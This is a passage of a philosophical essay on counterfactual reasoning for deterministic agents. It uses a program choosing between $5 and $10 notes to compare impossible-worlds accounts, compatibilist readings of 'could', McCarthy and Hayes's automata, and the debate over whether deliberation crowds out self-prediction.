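Defenders of impossible worlds deny that everything follows from an impossible supposition. "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" seems true, while "if Sam were a salmon, she would have wings" seems false. In their theory, any set of sentences can describe an impossible world, even if it leaves out some of what follows from them. So there can be a world where the code returns both 10 and 5, the universe pays $5, and it is false that it pays a million. A counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest worlds, possible or not, where its "if" part holds.

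*Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, by Kocurek and Jerzak, sets out a formal version of the theory of impossible worlds in which a function selects the closest worlds. The theorist has to supply the function, and philosophers disagree about even the most natural constraints on it. For example, one constraint would make "if P, then P" always true, but Daniel Nolan suggested a possible counterexample: "if nothing were true, nothing would be true". In some impossible worlds, the code returns 5 and the universe pays nothing. To get a fact about the $5, a realist would have to explain why those worlds are further away than the ones where it pays $5, and the theory does not explain this by itself.

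Kocurek and Jerzak take a middle position on conditionals whose "if" part breaks the laws of logic. They hold that such conditionals are trivially true unless the supposition changes the meaning of logical words such as "not" and "and". The Liar is the sentence "this sentence is not true". "If the Liar were both true and not true, the moon would be made of green cheese" sounds false. But if we add to the supposition that "not" and "and" keep their classical meanings, the conditional becomes hard to deny, since in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Kocurek and Jerzak conclude that the original sounded false because we had reinterpreted "not" and "and" according to some other logic, in which the supposition makes sense. They suggest extending this account to all conditionals with an impossible "if" part.

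The program that chooses between two notes compares their values on line 8 with the sign ">". If ">" meant "less than", the same code would return 5 and the universe would pay $5. This supposition is coherent and has a definite answer. But if `return` meant "return five less than what is written", the agent would also return 5, yet the payout would be $0, because the universe's own code also contains `return`. So what the agent would have got by returning 5 depends on which reinterpretation we choose.

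### The resistor

Realists can reply that line 5 of the argument doesn't follow from the lines before it. A single history may contain no case of something and the world may still settle what would have happened. John Wentworth's *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* defends this idea with an electrical circuit. Connect a 1 kΩ resistor to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 volt, and a current of 1 milliamp flows. Connect the same resistor to a source that holds the current at 1 milliamp, and the voltage across it is 1 volt. The readings are identical. Now replace the resistor with a 2 kΩ one:

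| | Fixed-voltage supply | Fixed-current source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kΩ resistor | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 1 mA |
| 2 kΩ resistor | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |

An engineer would say that the voltage causes the current in one circuit and that the current causes the voltage in the other. The forum member who came up with the example thought it showed that people's ideas about causality are not rooted in physics. Wentworth replied that they had left out the supply. Once we include it, the circuits differ physically, and we can check what each would do with another resistor by swapping one in and reading the meter.

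This is a good answer to a thoroughgoing nonrealist. Shmin says that in the smoking lesion problem, it makes no difference whether a lesion causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer or one of those two causes the other, because the probabilities are the same. But he allows that it might matter if someone could cure the lesion, which is like swapping the resistor.

A commenter pointed out that Wentworth's argument says we "can" swap the resistor, which is itself a counterfactual claim if nobody actually swaps it. Wentworth thought this was basically right and concluded that counterfactuals ultimately have to be in the map. But he denied that they are as subjective as this sounds, because a map has to match the territory to be useful, which limits its counterfactuals just as it limits its probabilities. On his view, facts about counterfactuals are relative to a model, and the world rules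 out many models.

In the same discussion, Shmin recommended giving up counterfactuals altogether and asking what a similar circuit will do if we change it, instead of what the original circuit would have done. Wentworth answered that agents can't avoid counterfactuals. In his example, a kidnapper threatens to shoot a child unless the parents pay. The parents are going to pay, but to decide this they need beliefs about what would happen if they didn't, and since they are made of atoms, they will do only one of the two. Shmin replied that future possibilities are never counterfactual. He finds it useless to suppose that something we know happened did not happen, with all else equal.

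Some evidence suggests that people benefit from thinking about the past in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on how people reflect on events such as a near-accident in an aircraft or a lost hand of blackjack. Those who think about what they could have done to get a better result are more persistent and perform better later. Shmin could reply that these people are really planning for similar future cases, but this reply works only if such cases arise.

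### Swapping the agent

We could try to test a single act by a program in the same way, by replacing `agent()` in the listing with a program that just returns 5 and running the universe. It pays $5. This involves no contradiction, because the new program has different code, and it gives the right answer about the notes.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, however, we again have to choose between replacing one call to `agent()` and replacing both. We can do both experiments and be certain of both results, but that doesn't settle which result answers "what if the agent defected?" Wentworth's account allows for this, since he thinks which counterfactuals to support is mainly a property of the map. The choice is easy in his circuit because it has only one resistor.

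Wentworth's experimenter also stands outside the circuit, as Alexei stands outside his game. To avoid depending on a human experimenter, Wentworth imagined leaving the circuit in the woods, where animals might turn the knob on the supply and the weather might alter the resistance. He doubted that what sometimes happens by accident was the right criterion. It would work badly for a program, because the equivalent accident would be a cosmic ray that makes the program return 5, and a program hit by a ray may have other faults.

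A resistor also contains no model of its circuit. Wentworth said that every system he had seen whose causal structure looked different from a distance than it did up close contained either feedback control or a model of itself. From a distance, turning a thermostat's dial seems simply to warm the room, but up close, the temperature and the heating act on each other. He called his thoughts on this very speculative. If they are right, the simple circuit is a poor guide to an agent that knows its own code.

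Finally, whatever we put in the agent's place is a different program, so neither this experiment nor any other can show what would have happened if this code had returned 5. The new resistor is a different resistor too, but that doesn't matter, because the question was about whatever resistor is in that position. An agent can likewise think of itself as whatever program fills its place, as long as nothing else in the world depends on its code. That condition holds for the two notes, so the claim that the $5 would have paid $5 is about as secure as the claims about the resistor. It fails when the agent has a twin, or when somebody has read its code to predict what it will do.

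## What does "could have done otherwise" mean for a program?

Replacing `agent()` with other code shows what a different program would be paid. But when Emmy says "I could have taken the $5", she is talking about herself, and she probably won't withdraw the claim when she learns that her choice had causes. Compatibilists think she doesn't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines their position as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. The only part of this that matters for a program is the claim that an agent can be able to do otherwise even in a deterministic world.

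Compatibilists defend that claim by explaining what "could" means. If one of their explanations fits the program with the two notes, "it could have returned 5" may be true without requiring a contradictory world in which the code returns both 5 and 10. The same explanation might also help with `what_if(5)`.

### If it had chosen to

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "she could have done otherwise" may mean only that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This can be true in a deterministic world, since it concerns only how her action depends on her choice.

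The choosing happens on line 8 of the program, which compares the two values. On Moore's reading, "it could have returned 5" means "it would have returned 5 if `value[5]` had been greater than `value[10]`", and lines 8 and 9 show that this is true. A program whose entire code is `return 10` contains nothing we could call choosing, so on this reading it could not have returned 5.

But what if the agent could not have chosen otherwise? Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he could have taken one. We can give the program a similar aversion by adding a line just before the comparison:

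```
7a      value[5] = -1
```

If payoffs are never negative, the altered program never takes the $5, however much it is worth. The conditional we read off lines 8 and 9 is still true, so Moore's reading still implies that the program could have taken it. We could apply the reading again and say the program could have chosen the $5 because it would have if it had chosen to choose it. But nothing in the code corresponds to choosing to choose, and the same objection would apply to that extra choice.

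A better reply is to look at what leads up to the choice. Suppose `what_if` works by reading line 3. If the universe paid $20 for taking the $5 note, the original program would take that note, but the altered one would still refuse it.

### Similar situations

In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) develop this idea of looking at several situations by treating "could have" as a claim about some set X of possible worlds. They use an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who described missing a very short putt and insisting that he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. On their account, he is right if he holes the putt in at least one world in X.

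The answer depends on which worlds X contains. If the laws are deterministic and X contains only worlds exactly like ours up to the putt, Austin misses in all of them. If X is too broad, it includes worlds where the golfer has had years of lessons, so even a hopeless golfer could have holed the putt. Taylor and Dennett recommend worlds that are close but not identical to ours. Austin seems to need such worlds too, since he says "further experiments" might confirm his belief, and any further experiment would take place in slightly different conditions.

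The main illustration in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010) is a pair of programs that play chess against each other. They get their random numbers from a deterministic generator, so restarting the computer and running everything again produces exactly the same series of games. Within the series, however, the games differ. According to a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, each game is one of the possible worlds in the set X and is evidence of what the programs can do. So if a program castles in some games, it may be true that it could have castled in a similar game in which it did not.

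One reader of the summary objected that this is like saying the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle. *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, from the website Information Philosopher, similarly complains that "I could have done otherwise" now means only that I could have if the past had been slightly different. The blogger replied that the game would play out the same way again, but that this is irrelevant to Taylor and Dennett's argument. When we hold people responsible, we care about what they do across a range of test situations.

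Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, raises a problem for the reply by criticizing an argument in Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*. Dennett describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule, in which some patterns of cells avoid collisions that would destroy them. He argues that whatever is avoided is avoidable, so not everything in a deterministic world is inevitable. Steward replies that the avoided collisions never happened, and people who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean only the things that do happen. To show that some actual event was not inevitable, Dennett has to say that a collision could have happened instead. This is true if we consider worlds slightly different from the actual one. But he defines determinism as the claim that at each instant there is exactly one physically possible future, which concerns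 only worlds identical to the actual one at that instant. She thinks his argument supports, at best, a much weaker conclusion than he wanted.

A compatibilist can accept two senses of "could". Taylor and Dennett would say we need the broader one even for steamships, because otherwise a ship now doing 20 knots could not do 25. In the broader sense, the program could have taken the $5, because it does so in the universe where taking the $5 pays $20. Even a nonrealist about untaken actions can accept this.

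### Cutting the agent out of the world

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) needed a definition of "can" because they wanted a program to decide what to do by comparing the results of the actions it can take, without denying that the program is a deterministic machine.

McCarthy and Hayes represent the world as a system of automata, simple machines that change state at each tick of a clock and send signals to one another along lines. To find out what automaton p can do, we cut every line that leaves p and feed in signals of our own. If some sequence of signals eventually brings about a condition, p can bring it about. We ignore whatever determines the signals p actually sends.

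In their example, all three automata start in state 0. Automaton 2 adds up what it receives. Automaton 1 sends it 2 at the first tick and 1 at every tick after that, while automaton 3 sends it nothing. So the state of automaton 2 goes 0, 2, 3, 4, and is never 1. But if we cut the line from automaton 1 and send a 1 in its place at the first tick, automaton 2 goes to state 1. Automaton 1 can therefore put automaton 2 in state 1, though it never will. Automaton 3 cannot, because whatever it sends, the 2 from automaton 1 arrives at the first tick and the total never goes down. McCarthy (2000), a later paper on free will, uses his four-year-old daughter's words "I can, but I won't" to describe such cases.

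This makes an automaton's abilities depend on its position in the system, not on what is inside it. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counterintuitive when applied to people. If we draw the automaton's boundary where a person's joints move, she can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get her over it. If we draw it further in, where the nerves reach the muscles, she can no longer do that, but she can ride a unicycle even if she never learned. If we draw it where she makes decisions, she cannot dial the President's secret number, because she doesn't know it. McCarthy and Hayes think all of these senses of "can" are useful and that it is a mistake to look for a single best one.

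The program with the two notes has the same problem. If we cut at the `return` statement, the agent can return 5, but it can also return 1,000,000, and line 3 will pay out a million dollars. To rule that out, we have to cut further in, at the comparison on line 8, where the only signals are "greater" and "not greater", so the only options left are the two notes.

Another choice arises if signals reach the system from outside. Suppose the notes are in two trays and a light shows which tray has the $10. No fixed hand movement is sure to get it, so in one sense Emmy can't be sure of getting the $10. In another sense she can, because an automaton in her place that responded to the light would get it every time. McCarthy and Hayes define both senses and don't say which is better.

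### Possible at which level?

Someone who knows enough can always find out which option a program will take. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who work out a chess program's next move by following the electronics. A person with less computing power could instead run the program on another computer. An ordinary chess player can only say that some moves would be disastrous and that the program will make one of the others. McCarthy calls the player's view a nondeterministic approximation to the real system.

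The philosopher Christian List goes further and argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world. Many physical states amount to the same state of an agent, with the same beliefs and desires, and they may lead to different actions. So even if the physical state allows only one future, the agent's state may allow several. He thinks the agent's level is the right one for questions about what an agent can do.

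Suppose a program must choose between two identical $10 notes and takes the left one if the computer's clock shows an even number. Its aims and beliefs are compatible with taking either note, and the clock determines which one it takes. List's reading works well here. It is less clear that the reading applies to the choice between the $5 and the $10, because a program that wants money, knows what the notes are worth and makes no mistakes takes the $10 whatever the clock shows. List could answer that the program chose by comparing the two notes, so we have to treat the $5 as an option to explain why it took the $10. A critic will say that a description on which both notes are possible omits what determines the choice. List can reply that the physical description also omits something, namely what the program was trying to do.

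### An item on a list

On a simple reading, "the program could move the rook" means that moving the rook is one of the moves it has to consider. A typical chess program lists the moves available in a position, scores each one and plays the one with the highest score. *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005), a post on a chess club's blog, quotes the AI professor David McAllester, who sees no difference between a person who has not yet decided between two options and a chess computer that has not finished its calculation.

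Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a similar account on LessWrong. A planning program starts from its present state, works out which actions lead to which states, labels those states reachable, and searches them for one that meets its goal. He thinks that our feeling that we could do something is what this labeling is like from the inside. The label can be correct for a state the program will never enter, because it means only that a certain action leads there. Slepnev's reduction of "could" defines the options as actions the agent can prove something about.

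*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002) gives the most explicit version. McCarthy's agent decides in two stages. It first works out the possible actions and their consequences, using a theory that does not specify which action will occur. It then takes the action whose consequences it prefers, and this second stage is deterministic. In his example, greedy John can do A1 and end up with $2 million or do A2 and end up with $1 million. John prefers whichever action leaves him richer, so it follows that he does A1. In the program with the two notes, lines 6 and 7 are the first stage and lines 8 to 10 are the second.

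This reading depends on what happens inside the agent. A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe by looking up each position in a table, and it might make exactly the same moves as a program that thinks ahead. McCarthy says the table program does not have free will in his sense, because it does not consider alternatives. To find out whether apes consider alternatives, he suggests an experiment in which a prize bounces off six baffles and the ape has to choose which way to push it. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. If the ape practices on 32 of them and then does well on the others without further trial and error, it is probably predicting where the prize will go instead of following a memorized rule.

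These readings give different answers about three programs that all take the $10. The question is whether each one could have returned 5.

| Reading of "could" | The original program | With line 7a added | Only `return 10` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have, if it had chosen to | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does so in some similar situation | Yes | No | No |
| Would, if we cut its output and sent a 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
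| Possible at the level of agents | Arguably | Doubtful | No |
| Is on the list it considers | Yes | Yes | No |

We could change some of these answers by choosing a wider set of situations or a different place to cut. That flexibility is useful in ordinary talk about ability, but it may be less welcome to someone who hoped to discover the agent's options in the world.

### Is the output up to the program?

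Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known challenge to all of these readings. He imagines a judge who decides not to raise his hand, though raising it would save a criminal from execution. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge was born and the laws of nature together imply that he doesn't raise it. So if he could have raised it, he could have made a statement about the distant past or the laws false. Nobody can do either, so he couldn't have raised his hand.

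This is a stronger argument than the old fatalist one, that if it is already true what I will do, I have to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, philosophers generally agree that the fatalist is making a mistake, because something can be true without being necessary. However, the fatalist does better with programs than with people, because what a fixed program returns is a mathematical truth, and so a necessary one. For the program, van Inwagen's argument becomes:

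1. The code and the rules of arithmetic together imply that the program returns 10.
2. What the code says is not up to the program, because somebody wrote it before the program ran.
3. The rules of arithmetic are not up to it either.
4. So it is not up to the program whether it returns 10.

David Lewis replied to van Inwagen by distinguishing two abilities. The judge would have an incredible power if he could break a law of nature by raising his hand, or cause something else to break one. But a compatibilist needs to say only that the judge could have done something such that, had he done it, a law would have been broken. On Lewis's account, the violation, a small miracle, would have come before the judge's act, so the act would not have caused it. Lewis thinks the judge has this second ability, that it is harmless, and that van Inwagen's argument rules out only the first.

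To adapt this to the program, we have to decide what would have been different if it had returned 5. Arithmetic has no equivalent of a small miracle, so we can't say that arithmetic would have been violated. We can say instead that the program's code would have been different. Returning 5 would not have rewritten the code, just as raising his hand would not have caused the miracle. Taylor's policy-dependent source code has this structure.

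Someone on van Inwagen's side could object that a program with different code is a different program, whereas the judge would still be the same person if one of his neurons had fired. The objection fails if we treat the agent as whatever program occupies a given place in the universe, as McCarthy and Hayes do when they define "can".

Taylor and Dennett question whether it matters that the remote past implies the action. If determinism is true, the state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for Kennedy's death. But this doesn't tell us what caused his death, because a cause is usually something without which the event would not have happened. If Betty trips Arthur and he falls, we blame Betty because he would not have fallen otherwise. The payout likewise depends on which note the program returns, and the same note would earn the same $10 in universes with very different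 histories. This explains well why the program's choice matters, but it assumes we already know what would have happened without the trip.

### What would the $5 have paid?

Anna Salamon, another LessWrong writer on decision theory, divides a deliberating agent's work into "could", "would" and "should". The agent lists what it could do, works out what would happen in each case, and uses that to decide what it should do. The table above is only about "could". Line 6 of the program already lists the options as `[5, 10]`, and the difficulty is in line 7.

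Moore's reading gives us the note the program would have returned if it had chosen differently, but not what it would have been paid. The set of options gives us even less, since it can include a note before anyone has worked out what the note is worth. List's account gives us the level at which to look for possible actions, but we would still need to find out what each one leads to.

Filling in the payoff from similar situations can be worse than having no answer. The original program could have taken the $5 because it does so in a universe that pays $20 for it. If `what_if(5)` reported what happens in that universe, it would return 20, and the program would take the $5 in the actual universe and get only $5. A program that responds well to its situation takes the $5 only where the $5 is better, so the situations that show it could take the $5 are bad evidence about what it would get by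 taking it here. Conditional probability had the same problem in the example of the man buying $1 bills for $1,000.

Taylor and Dennett have a separate rule for "would". To evaluate "if P, then Q would have happened", we should choose a set of worlds that are otherwise very similar to ours, including some where P is true and some where it is false, and likewise for Q. The conditional is true if Q holds in every world in the set where P does. They use the rule to answer Kit Fine's objection to Lewis, about whether there would have been a nuclear war if Nixon had pressed the button. A world in which a wire fails and nothing happens seems much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Their rule makes us include worlds with wars, and discourages us from adding worlds with broken wires for convenience.

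For the two notes, the rule gives the right answer if we leave line 3 alone, because then the $5 pays $5 in every world where the program takes it. But the rule doesn't specify how the program came to take it. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent might defect while its twin still cooperates, or both might defect. The first world changes fewer actions, but the second keeps the fact that the twins run the same code, so it is unclear which is more similar to ours. Taylor and Dennett say that choosing the set of worlds is not always easy, and that this vagueness is inherent in counterfactual thinking.

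McCarthy and Hayes come closest to filling in line 7. Once we cut the agent's output and send a 5 in its place, we can run the system and see the payoff. They apply the same method to "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", and say that a program could use such sentences to learn from its mistakes. The cut resembles Pearl's later interventions. It also handles the program that always returns Low, on which proof-based UDT failed. If we cut that program's output and send High, Med and Low in turn, we get 3, 2 and 1, so High was its best action. No spurious proof can interfere, because the code that always returns Low is disconnected.

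But the result depends on how we divide the world into automata, as the twins show:

- If they are two automata, cutting the agent's line leaves the twin's choice as it was, and the agent should defect, as CDT says.
- If they are one automaton with a single line that forks, a signal on that line changes both choices, as in Soares and Fallenstein's graph, and the agent should cooperate.
- If they are one automaton with two lines, the definition lets us send a different signal down each. The agent can then defect while making its twin cooperate, and get 3.

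McCarthy and Hayes knew that their definition depended on how the world is divided into automata. They imagine two Martians looking at a room full of people. One treats each person as an automaton, and the other puts all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can argue that a head interacts more with its own body than with other heads, especially once everyone goes home. McCarthy and Hayes add that, of all the automata with a given number of states, very few divide into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so one that does is very unlikely to have a second such division. They conclude that our usual division into people and things is almost certainly "unique, objective and usually preferred", and that the counterfactuals based on it are preferred too.

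This is an argument for a kind of realism, and it supports assigning a value of $5 to the $5 note. It also implies that the agent should defect against its twin, because the twins exchange no signals while they choose and so count as two automata. To conclude that the agent should cooperate, we have to group the twins by what they compute, which is more like what the second Martian does with the heads. Someone could defend that grouping, but not for the reason McCarthy and Hayes give.

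McCarthy's later theory avoids spurious counterfactuals in another way. Its function Result gives the situation an action would lead to, and the theory has a rule that if an action occurs, the action's result is the next situation. When the theory implies that greedy John does A1, the result of his doing A2 is still a situation in which he has $1 million. This causes no contradiction because that situation doesn't come next.

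The drawback is that someone has to supply the results. John's theory contains the $1 million because McCarthy wrote it there, and the theory would be just as consistent if he had written $0. McCarthy says that the results an agent computes are approximate situations it uses to make decisions, not full states of the world. He thinks that inventing what kind of thing these results should be is part of the problem of building human-level AI.

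## Can an agent deliberate if it can predict its own choice?

McCarthy's greedy John can deduce that he will take the $2 million and still know what the other action would have paid, because McCarthy wrote that payoff into the theory. Other agents have to get their alternatives from their own beliefs. Suppose an action counts as an option only if the agent might take it, as far as it knows. Then an agent that knows it will take the $10 has only one option and nothing to deliberate about.

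The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this conflict is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions:

- Weak thesis: an agent that is making a choice does not give any of its options a probability of zero or one.
- Strong thesis: it does not give its options any probabilities at all.

The strong thesis is surprising, because someone choosing between red and white wine usually has some idea which she will order. Its main defenders are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assign probabilities to things under one's own control.

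### Betting on oneself

Their main argument starts from a standard way to measure probabilities. If you would pay at most $90 for a bet that pays $200 when it rains, your betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and we can take that as your probability of rain. This works only if you would use the same rate for other bets on rain.

Spohn argues that no such rate exists for your own actions. Suppose Emmy is choosing between the two notes and someone offers her a bet that she will take the $5. She can make sure she wins, so she only has to ask whether the bet's net gain makes up for taking the $5 instead of the $10.

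| Price of the bet | Pays if she takes the $5 | Net gain | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $106 | $6 | Bet and take the $5, for $11 in all |
| $1 | $4 | $3 | Refuse the bet and take the $10 |

If these were bets on the weather, accepting the first would make sense only if Emmy thought rain at least 94% likely, and refusing the second only if she thought it at most 25% likely, so no single probability would justify both choices. Rabinowicz points out that the argument assumes Emmy is certain she will do whatever is best once she has bet.

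Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent's betting rate for the action she prefers is always 1. Suppose Emmy prefers the $10, and a bet pays $1 if she takes it. She should be willing to pay any price up to $1 for the bet, because she can take the $10 and win. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain to take the $10, and by the weak thesis the $5 is no longer an option. The same would happen in every choice, so there would never be an option for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have probabilities for her own choices. He calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" because they play no part in deciding, though he doesn't think that having them is contradictory.

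### The opposition

Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek both deny that probabilities are always betting rates. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of his high confidence that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would be much less confident, since he can picture himself still awake at 5 a.m. The bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure, and a bet on one's own choice can do the same.

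Rabinowicz adds that if Emmy has any doubt about whether she will take the $10, she should be wary of paying the full $1 for a bet that she will. Levi replies that she controls both whether she bets and whether she takes the $10, so there is no room for this doubt. If she does have it, he says, she is thinking about herself as an onlooker would, and he agrees that onlookers can assign probabilities to her choices. I think this is their main disagreement, and it depends on how much control we assume a deliberating agent has.

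Hájek also objects to the idea that an action stops being an option once the agent has ruled it out. You can be certain that you will order the red wine and still be able to order the white. And even if you are certain that you will choose rationally, you may need to deliberate to find out which choice is rational.

He also thinks the strong thesis leaves too many other things without probabilities. If you believe your twin will choose as you do, the thesis implies that you can't have a probability for the twin's choice either, since it would have to equal the probability of your own.

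James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. But he thinks an agent can avoid it and still assign probabilities to its own actions, as long as it doesn't use those probabilities to calculate the value of any action. On his view, an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling. As Emmy comes to see that the $10 is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide to take it. Her added confidence is justified because it helps bring about that decision, and once she is certain, she has decided.

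### A proposed settlement

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce treats an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, while Levi reserves "prediction" for beliefs based on ordinary evidence. Both accept that a deliberating agent does not decide what to do by looking at evidence of what it is likely to do.

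*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains why, using the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you look for evidence about yourself. If they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you just consider whether it is raining. In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a bed and breakfast can sensibly ask a guest to predict whether he will order toast tomorrow. But if she asks him to decide about today's toast and also to predict whether he will order it, asking for the prediction adds nothing, because he can answer only by deciding. In a simpler example from the forum post *Learning can be deciding*, you can find the right answer to "Will I blink in the next five seconds?" by blinking.

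Liu and Price don't think the missing probabilities are a serious problem. A satnav has no current route while recalculating, and an agent making up its mind is in a similar state. They admit that the thesis depends on what we count as the agent. Suppose your phone predicts your choices from your past purchases while you deliberate. If the phone is part of you, you do have probabilities for your options. They reply that the phone isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision.

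In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) goes further and rejects the weak thesis. Suppose a close friend is sure that you will decide to adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgment, so you are sure too, but you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. Hieronymi thinks you can still make the decision without forgetting the prediction.

She distinguishes between an outcome that is certain and one that your efforts can't change. If you have a 30% chance of developing an illness and can do nothing to change it, the outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in deliberating about it. If you are certain to accept a job because you are certain to decide to, the outcome still depends on your decision. On this account, deliberation requires that the outcome depend on the decision, and the agent need not be ignorant of it.

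### When the agent can read its own code

People rarely have enough evidence to be certain of their own choices, whereas a program may have a complete description of itself. Decision theorists also often assume that an ideal agent is logically omniscient, giving probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. If such an agent knows its own code, it also knows what the code returns. It therefore knows its choice before comparing the notes, so by the weak thesis it never deliberates. Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that deliberation, understood as figuring out what to do, is unnecessary for the deductively omniscient. Hájek says the right slogan for such agents would be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

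The strong thesis doesn't help here. If the agent had no probability for "this code returns 10", it could have none for "2 + 2 = 4" either. Both sentences are provable, so they are provably equivalent, and a logically omniscient agent must treat provably equivalent sentences alike. Hájek's worry about the twin therefore extends to every provable sentence of arithmetic.

Real programs are not logically omniscient and have to work out what they will do. They can't do this by running their own code before they decide, because running the code to the end, on any machine, is making the decision. If `what_if` started by calling `agent()` to see which note it takes, that call would reach line 7 and call `agent()` again, and the program would never finish. Using the result of a copy that started earlier would not avoid the problem, because the copy would need a working `what_if` to finish comparing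 the notes.

A program can sometimes predict its own choice without working out what each option pays. The altered program in the last section sets the value of the $5 to −1 just before the comparison, so anyone who reads that line, including the program, can tell that it will take the $10.

No shortcut for predicting behavior works for every program. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who always does the opposite of what he is predicted to do. Suppose a process f accurately predicts any process, and a process g takes a prediction of its own behavior and does something else. If g uses f to predict itself, either the prediction is wrong or g does what f predicted. The argument resembles the proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. So even a deterministic agent with complete information can't always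 predict itself. The chicken rule uses this kind of contrariness to keep an agent from proving what it won't do.

### Knowing before and knowing after

Everyone in this dispute accepts that an agent can know its choice after making it. Suppose Emmy works out what both notes pay and decides on the $10. She then knows that she will take it, but this does no harm because she has already finished with `what_if`. If she knows her choice earlier, she may use that knowledge to value the notes.

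The five-and-ten agent has the earlier kind of foreknowledge. It acts on a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, and that proof relies on the claim that the agent takes the $5. The agent gets this claim from its own code before it has compared the notes, and the comparison depends on it. This foreknowledge is strange, though, since the claim is true only because the agent acts on the proof.

On Joyce's account, an agent's beliefs about its own decision can be self-fulfilling. If Emmy were sure that she would decide on the $5, she would decide on it, and likewise for the $10. So she can rightly believe either, and her preferences determine which one she believes. Löb's theorem also starts from a self-fulfilling claim, one that would be true if it were provable. But the system can then prove the claim whether or not the result is good for the agent. If the agent stops at the first suitable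 proof, it has no later step in which its preferences could correct the result.

In a comment on Hájek, Vavova describes the thesis as the view that it is irrational to take predictions of your own act into account while deliberating. This is too strict as a general rule, though the five-and-ten agent seems a good example of why someone would believe it. In Hieronymi's example, a player predicts that she will lose a match and decides to lose on purpose to save her strength. Bob, if he enjoys defying predictions, also has a reason to consider what he is likely to do.

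Joyce's narrower rule describes the mistake better. The agent decided what the $10 was worth from the fact that it would not take it. Joyce says that neither CDT nor EDT does this, because an action's probability drops out of the calculation of its value. In EDT, however, a probability of zero does not drop out, and a logically omniscient agent assigns zero to any action it knows it won't take.

### Is ignorance enough, and is it necessary?

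An agent can be uncertain of its choice and still have bad counterfactuals. The agent that takes its best action only when a cosmic ray hits it is never certain what it will do, but it still thinks the $100 is worth −$900.

Eisenstat's counterexample shows that not knowing its own choice isn't enough for an agent that uses proofs either. If PA could prove that his agent won't take action 1, it could also prove that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would take it. So PA can't rule out action 1, yet it still proves the misleading conditional about that action.

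Whether an agent must be ignorant of its own choice to deliberate depends on how it gets its counterfactuals. If it relies on material conditionals, or on conditional probabilities defined as ratios, it must be ignorant, because neither can help it evaluate an action it has ruled out. A designer who wants to keep using these methods has to prevent the agent from learning its choice too early, or make it set aside what it has learned.

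Other agents can deliberate without being ignorant of their choice. If `what_if` reads the payoff from line 3, it returns 5 for the $5 note even if the program is certain to take the $10. Conditional probabilities can work similarly. Frank Ramsey, whom Liu and Price quote, thought one could have a degree of belief in a result given an action without having a definite degree of belief in the action. Hájek likewise treats conditional probability as basic rather than defining it as a ratio. An agent with basic conditional probabilities can be certain that it won't take the $5 and also certain that it gets $5 if it does. But the probability axioms don't require the second certainty, so whoever builds the agent has to give it the right conditional probabilities or a way to find them.

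## How are counterfactuals built into an agent's model?

Most optimization methods rely on arg max, an operation that takes a function from actions to payoffs and returns the action with the highest payoff. The world of the two notes is not such a function, because `universe()` takes no argument and always pays $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of mismatch a type error, a programmer's term for supplying one kind of thing where the code requires another.

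Before an embedded agent can use arg max, someone has to turn its world into a function. There are at least four ways to do this. Each can give the right answer for the $5 note, but only after the modeler makes some choices by hand.

### Replacing the agent with a variable

The most direct way is to edit the description of the world. We delete the call to `agent()` and make the note an input:

```
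def world(note):
    return note
```

`world(5)` returns 5 and `world(10)` returns 10, so `what_if` can call `world`. Spurious proofs can't interfere, because the edited description doesn't mention the agent's code and the payout no longer depends on what that code returns.

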